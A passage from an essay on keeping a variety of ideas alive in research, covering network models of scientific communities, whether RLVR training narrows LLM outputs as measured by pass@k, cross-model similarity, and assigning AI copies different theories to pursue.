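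Larger communities also need the protection less. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 0.501, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. The ring was right 100% of the time but took 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few scientists, their samples are small or the theories are very similar. Even then, they find it strange to respond to a shortage of data by hiding some of it. They would rather scientists kept trying the less promising option or required stronger evidence before dropping a theory. In a related model, scientists who, 35% of the time, tried the option they thought worse did better when they were all connected to one another.

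Stubbornness is only one of several ways to get variety. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* draws a similar conclusion from a wider range of research. It argues that inertia in individuals, noise in communication and sparse networks all help groups by keeping different solutions under consideration while the group decides.

Patel's examples are hard cases, but not all of them fit these models. Zollman's scientists learn about a method only if somebody uses it. This is roughly true of ulcer treatments, but astronomers could observe the planets whichever theory they believed. Heliocentrism needed supporters to do theoretical work like Kepler's. No pattern of communication could have helped astronomers choose between Copernicus and Brahe from planetary positions, since both systems predict the same ones.

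The models also assume that scientists start with different opinions. The network can preserve that variety but not create it. In the 2007 model, a scientist who thinks the new method is worse never tries it. If everyone started with the same low opinion of it, nobody would find out that it was better. A community of copies of one AI model might be in that position.

### Does RLVR reduce variety?

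Copies of a model don't always give the same answer. Researchers often measure the useful part of this variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a community of k copies, this matters more than the chance of success on a single attempt, as long as someone can recognise the right idea.

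Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and found that original models overtake RLVR-trained ones given enough attempts. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

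Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one mathematics benchmark that the models could solve. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Making the trained model's choices more random didn't close the gap, and using 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped only slightly.

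One possible cause is the way GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts use a common approach and one uses a rare approach. On 19 problems in 20, the seven pass and the rare one fails, which gives it an advantage of −2.65. On the other problem, only the rare approach works, and it gets +2.65. Unless the model can distinguish the two kinds of problem, the 19 penalties will outweigh the single reward and the model will abandon the rare approach. It will then do better on average but fail on the one problem in 20. The research programmes Patel wants to protect are much like the rare approach, in that they usually fail but occasionally lead to a breakthrough.

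The effect is probably not a fixed limit on RLVR, though. Nvidia's researchers got a different result by training for longer on more varied tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training tasks can take a model beyond its original abilities. Yue and colleagues themselves found that a model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's reasoning.

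Testing on short problems also understates what RLVR adds. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 37%. Even if training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, the original model would not have produced the proof in any realistic number of attempts. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with the view that RLVR adds nothing that matters.

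A research programme needs this reliability because somebody has to carry it through many steps. It also needs an unusual starting point, which extra reliability doesn't supply. We can learn little about starting points from pass@k, since it counts a problem as solved whether the model found one correct approach or ten.

### Are different models alike?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that a developer might not gain much variety by using models from several companies. It collected open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots, and reported strong similarity both between one model's answers on repeated runs and between different models' answers. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, it described the models' answers as falling into just two clusters.

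*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. It found one dominant image in the answers, followed by a long tail of different ones. It also objects that the earlier paper measured similarity by comparing answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Two metaphors about time will look alike on that measure because they share a topic. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* treated as convergence. The critique leaves open whether the hivemind is real.

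Metaphors are also very different from research programmes. Epoch's finding that models reused existing ideas in research tasks is more relevant. One reader of Patel's essay similarly complained that the models all have very similar personalities, and that none of them gets hung up on a crazy idea and chases it to the end.

Even moderate similarity would matter a lot in a large community. If N judges make equally large errors, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then averaging their opinions is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

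effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent judges, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that a rival theory deserves to be dropped. The formula applies to estimates, such as the odds on a theory, so it doesn't mean that a thousand copies can do only two people's work.

### Giving copies different starting points

One bias Patel had in mind in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Nielsen was Einstein's early interest in whether anyone can tell gravity from acceleration. A developer can assign starting points like this, for example by telling one copy of a model to assume that the Earth moves and another to assume that it doesn't, then asking each for the best theory it can build. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that prompting reliably raised the measured variety of models' answers,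 which is modest evidence that such instructions can work. The test measured how much answers differed, but a copy would also have to do good work on an unpopular idea for a long time.

Kitcher imagined a philosopher-monarch who could assign every scientist to a theory, then looked for incentives that might have the same effect in the real world. A developer with a thousand copies of a model has nearly the same power as that monarch. She can assign some of them to the less likely theory without offering a prize or needing them to believe it.

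An AI copy that works on a theory without believing it would have an advantage over a stubborn human, because it can pursue the theory as hard as possible and still report honestly how likely it is to be right. The mathematician Henri Poincaré came very close to special relativity, but in 1909 he still thought that moving objects shrink because some force compresses them. Nielsen suspects that Poincaré's expertise got in his way. Someone this attached to an idea may keep it alive, but is a poor judge of how well it is doing.

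An AI's research programme is also much easier to preserve while it is inactive. Prout's hypothesis lasted for most of a century because new chemists kept taking it up, and a human programme can die when its last supporter retires. A developer can save an AI copy's notes, stop running it, and restart it thirty years later when a new instrument appears, without anyone having to defend the programme in the meantime. Giving the notes to a newer model would be even better.

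She still has to decide when to stop. For two theories of similar plausibility, Kitcher works out that splitting the community is better than putting everyone on the favourite if:

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, which add up to 1, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. u₁ is the value of having everyone on the true theory from the start, and u₂ is the smaller value of reaching it after a split. If p is 0.75 and u₂ is 80% of u₁, splitting is better until the more probable theory reaches a probability of 80%. If copies are so cheap that u₂ is nearly equal to u₁, that limit rises to 87.5%. The exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously, particularly when the odds are this unequal, but they show how cheap copies could justify working on a weaker theory for longer.

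A list of assignments can only contain ideas that somebody has thought of. A developer in 1900 could have written "assume that no frame of reference is special", but she would have had little reason to choose that sentence over thousands of others. She could have a model generate thousands of such assumptions and give each to a few copies, since running them costs little. This would explore more assumptions than human science ever has. But the copies might still never question an assumption that they all make without noticing, the way chemists once assumed that pure chlorine contains only one kind of atom.

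### Experiments still cost money

A developer can run a hundred copies of an AI model on a hundred theories of gravity, but experiments are still expensive, and she can't build a billion-dollar detector for each theory.

Dividing a fixed budget among more programmes also makes it more likely that a good one will have no successes by chance. Suppose a laboratory can afford 300 protein tests, and each of its programmes would produce a working design 10.9% of the time, as in OpenAI's tests. If it divides the tests among three programmes, each gets 100, and the chance that a given programme has no successes is about 1 in 100,000. If it divides them among 30, each gets ten, and the chance rises to about 32%. A manager who then closes the programmes with no successes will make the same mistake as Zollman's scientists.

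Thinking can reduce this cost but not remove it. Copies can work out what each theory predicts, drop the theories that contradict existing data, and look for a measurement on which several of the remaining ones disagree. One experiment can then test many programmes at once, much as the same few observations of muons bore on both Einstein's theory and Lorentz's. If the remaining theories all predict the same result, the developer can store them cheaply until someone thinks of a better experiment.
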